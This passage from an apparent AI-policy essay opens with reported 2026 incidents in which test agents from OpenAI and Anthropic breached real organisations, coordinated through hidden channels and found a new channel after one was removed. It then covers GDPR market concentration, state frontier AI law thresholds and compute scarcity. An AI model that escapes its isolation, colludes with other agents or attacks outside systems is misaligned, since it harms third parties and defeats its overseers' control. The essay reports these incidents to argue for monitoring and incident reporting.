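Several incidents in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on whether developers understand their own models, which critics usually assume when they compare officials with developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

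METR investigated the incident for its August 2026 report and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's researchers had reportedly noticed and removed an earlier channel between agents, but the agents found another.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Some of the breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, which had left the models with internet access (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Although Anthropic had the best possible access to these models, it took about three months to learn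 what they had done.

The government's testers had a similar failure. On 28 July the British institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Eastern Eye reports that the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. That is much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, though both companies run far more tests and so have more to watch.

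These incidents weaken Howard's argument that a developer with full access will always know more than the government. Developers do know more about how they trained a model, but nobody reliably predicted how the agents would behave. To find out what had happened, the companies needed closer monitoring of their own systems, not a secret theory of AI. Unlike any developer, an outside body can test competing companies' unreleased models and notice when the same problem appears in several of them.

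However, an agency that understands models no better than their developers do could still halt a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This shared ignorance is a better argument for rules that don't depend on prediction, such as requiring companies to monitor their agents and report serious incidents quickly. In September, the chair of the House of Commons' science committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's October plans left incident reporting under consideration, and Polo noted that it might apply only to the operators of essential services that were attacked. The Budget that month provided £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Unless developers have to report incidents,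 the unit may not learn of one until the victim does.

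## The EU's data protection law and whether regulation favours large firms

Even an honest and expert regulator can strengthen the largest companies, because they can spread the cost of following its rules over more revenue. Critics of AI regulation therefore expect it to give a few firms a larger share of the market. Economists have tested a similar claim about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has limited how companies collect and use personal data.

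### Why the same rule costs small firms more

Suppose a law costs every company $20 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. This invented sum is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. More generally, if complying costs a fixed amount *F* plus a proportion *c* of revenue *R*, the burden as a share of revenue is

*F*/*R* + *c*.

Only the first term shrinks as a company grows. Rules therefore favour large firms when the work is much the same at any size, as with writing a safety policy, but much less when the work grows with the business, as with answering customers who ask to see their data.

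Waiting for approval can also favour large firms. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that "paperwork favors the powerful", since big firms can survive a delayed launch while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. A startup that spent $10 million a month and had nothing else to sell would need $60 million to get through a six-month review. In their 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, Chilson and Thierer add that established companies gain from raising their rivals' costs. That gives them a reason to seek regulatory capture, but the fixed cost would help them even if they had not lobbied for the rule.

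Penalties can also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company earning €100 million therefore risks up to 20% of its revenue, while one earning more than €500 million risks up to 4%. Regulators can impose less than the maximum.

### Website technology after the GDPR

Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so researchers can record which ones a site uses. The GDPR can make a website's owner jointly responsible for what vendors do with visitors' data, which gives the owner a reason to drop vendors they don't trust.

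Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, connecting to each as if from France. A week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. Vendor concentration rose from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares and ranges from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly.

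| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 1 week | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

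Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Without them, it would have fallen by about 6%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook both lost customers, but smaller vendors lost more. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%.

This result supports the critics' conclusion better than it supports their usual explanation, because the study did not measure what vendors spent on compliance. It found that websites preferred the big vendors, perhaps because these offered better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. The researchers also tested whether large firms gained because users consent more readily to familiar names. This probably mattered little, since concentration rose by about the same amount on sites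 with and without consent tools.

The effect had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most. It might have lasted longer under stricter enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so even after returning to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. The study had no clean control group to test this, because the GDPR also applies to foreign sites that target Europeans.

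Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law took effect and six months after. They counted all of Google's services as one firm and found that its overall share rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics (from 39.4%) and 0.4 in advertising (from 27.1%), but fell by 1.1 in video and audio players (from 75.8%) and 0.4 in the services that deliver websites' content (from 70.6%). Overall concentration rose by 1.7%, a tenth of the increase that Johnson and colleagues found.

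The results probably differ because the second study used several months of data collected from servers in California, whereas the 17% figure describes what a French visitor would have seen after one week. Peukert and colleagues do not claim that the GDPR caused the changes. However, they found that piracy websites, which ignore most regulation, did not significantly change their use of vendors, which suggests that the law played a role. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the GDPR temporarily helped Google's market share, but weak evidence that it permanently changed the industry's structure.

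### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have succeeded. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that users would lose 32% of the value they got from apps in the long run.

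Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that developers would have to update old apps or have them removed from the Play Store, and it was also getting better at detecting copies of popular apps. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR began to apply. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no comparable drop in 2018.

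This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the law reduced the number of new ones, because Janßen and colleagues report that new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up can't explain. Something else, such as a maturing market, might have affected both stores. In the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers show that the law had some effect, and the survey missed developers who had already given up.

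The study did not measure the biggest companies' market share, and fewer apps do not necessarily increase it. But if nobody can predict which new products will succeed, a rule that discourages half of them will probably discourage some that would have challenged these companies.

### Benefits the studies did not measure

None of the three studies puts a value on privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The 32% loss that Janßen and colleagues estimate leaves out any improvement in privacy that users don't notice or appreciate. The law appears to have achieved some of its aims. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in the use of third-party cookies, the small files that let vendors recognise a browser. Vendors' privacy policies also became more informative. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, apps became less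 intrusive, although according to the study itself this partly continued an earlier trend.

Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices either, so their work doesn't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more. The studies measure some of the GDPR's negative effects, but they cannot show whether Europeans would have been better off without it.

### Size thresholds in state AI laws

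The GDPR applies to a two-person app studio as well as to Google. American lawmakers have mostly avoided applying their frontier AI laws to small firms. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers". These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

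New York first defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. It then adopted California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden says New York's definition of a frontier model still includes a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but the amended text on the New York State Senate website uses only the number of operations.

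Developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties. In New York, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time they release it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are exempt, including most AI startups. A startup that retrains another developer's frontier model may not be exempt, because the law counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes.

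Illinois has gone furthest by requiring annual independent third-party audits, but only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, so there is no evidence yet on how they affect competition. There is also no good evidence yet on how smaller developers have fared under the state laws generally.

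With these thresholds, fixed costs favour smaller companies, since a company with $100 million in revenue avoids the audit that its larger rivals have to buy. The burden relative to revenue is greatest just above the threshold. If the large developers' duties cost the hypothetical $20 million, a company earning $501 million would pay about 4% of its revenue and one earning $499 million would pay nothing, so a growing company might delay a product or a merger to stay below the threshold. Lawmakers could avoid this jump by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

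Only a handful of models now exceed the training compute threshold, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Smaller companies will train some of these models as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test will then do more to protect those companies from the stricter rules, but it could also exempt dangerous models. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes findings that smaller companies' models may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further laws may be needed.

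Fines still favour large firms. New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is 0.0025% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion, but would be a far larger share of a small developer's revenue.

### How far the GDPR's effects carry over to frontier AI

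Making an app can cost very little, so complying with the GDPR could add a lot to the cost. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can try it whatever the rules, as Altman told the Senate in 2023. If a newcomer needed $1 billion of computing to reach the frontier, an extra $20 million for compliance would raise its costs by 2%. An investor willing to risk $1 billion would probably not withdraw over another $20 million. Compliance costs could do more harm to companies that train cheaper models some way behind the frontier, but the state laws' thresholds exempt most of them.

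A long wait for approval would be a bigger obstacle, so the argument in Out of Control is fairly strong against requiring every developer to get permission before releasing a model. It is much weaker against reports and audits that apply only to the largest companies.

The preference for well-known suppliers may be more likely than the fixed costs to recur under AI regulation. A hospital that feared legal trouble over an AI product might choose a large developer for the same reasons that websites kept Google. Startups exempt from the Illinois audits would save money but have no official audit to show cautious customers, which could strengthen this preference. They could pay for an audit voluntarily, but they would then lose part of the saving.

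### Scarce compute and the owners of existing data centres

A halt on construction could concentrate the market without imposing any compliance costs. The New Republic argues that restricting data centres would reduce the supply of computing power and raise its price until only the largest companies could afford it. Its essay gives no price data, and whether this would happen depends mainly on demand.

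Suppose the supply of compute is fixed and demand at the old price grows by a factor of *d*. In a simple model, the price rises by a factor of

*d*^(1/*ε*),

where *ε* is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If demand doubles and *ε* is 1, the price also doubles, and a startup with $50 million to spend gets half as much computing as before. If buyers cut back easily and *ε* is 2, the price rises by 41%. If they will pay almost anything and *ε* is 0.5, it quadruples.

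This can happen only if supply stays fixed, which means that owners cannot put many more chips into existing buildings and customers cannot rent enough capacity abroad. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill comes close to meeting these conditions because it would restrict upgrades as well as construction and block most exports of American AI hardware. The local moratoria do not come close, since they have delayed only a small part of planned capacity.

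The gains would go to the owners of the chips, who may not be the developers using them. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, so it could face higher prices when its contracts ended, while a company with its own data centres would avoid the increase. That company would still forgo the higher rent it could charge others for its chips, but it would be wealthier and have a guaranteed supply. Bitcoin miners outside China made a similar gain after the Chinese ban, but only until new machines arrived. A construction ban would keep out new capacity, so owners could keep their gains for as long as the ban lasted.

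Supporters of a moratorium can reply that unrestricted building also concentrates ownership. The largest sites are growing so fast that few companies can afford to build the next one. Construction concentrates ownership when the largest owners build a greater share of new capacity than they already hold. If a few companies own 60% of all compute and build 80% of the new capacity, their share will reach 70% once total compute has doubled. Under a freeze, their share would stay at 60% unless they bought or rented capacity from others, which they would have a strong reason to do.

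These percentages are invented. Even if the real ones are similar, the reply is limited because a startup can rent time in a data centre instead of owning one, as long as it can afford the price. New construction keeps that price down, even when a few companies own most of the buildings, if those companies compete for customers. If they don't, or if they keep the best chips for their own models, the startup may be no better off than under a freeze.

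Under either policy, a government could require data centres to reserve some capacity for small developers. Brazil's proposed REDATA programme, which was still under debate when The New Republic described it, similarly aims to allocate 10% of each data centre's processing capacity to the domestic market.
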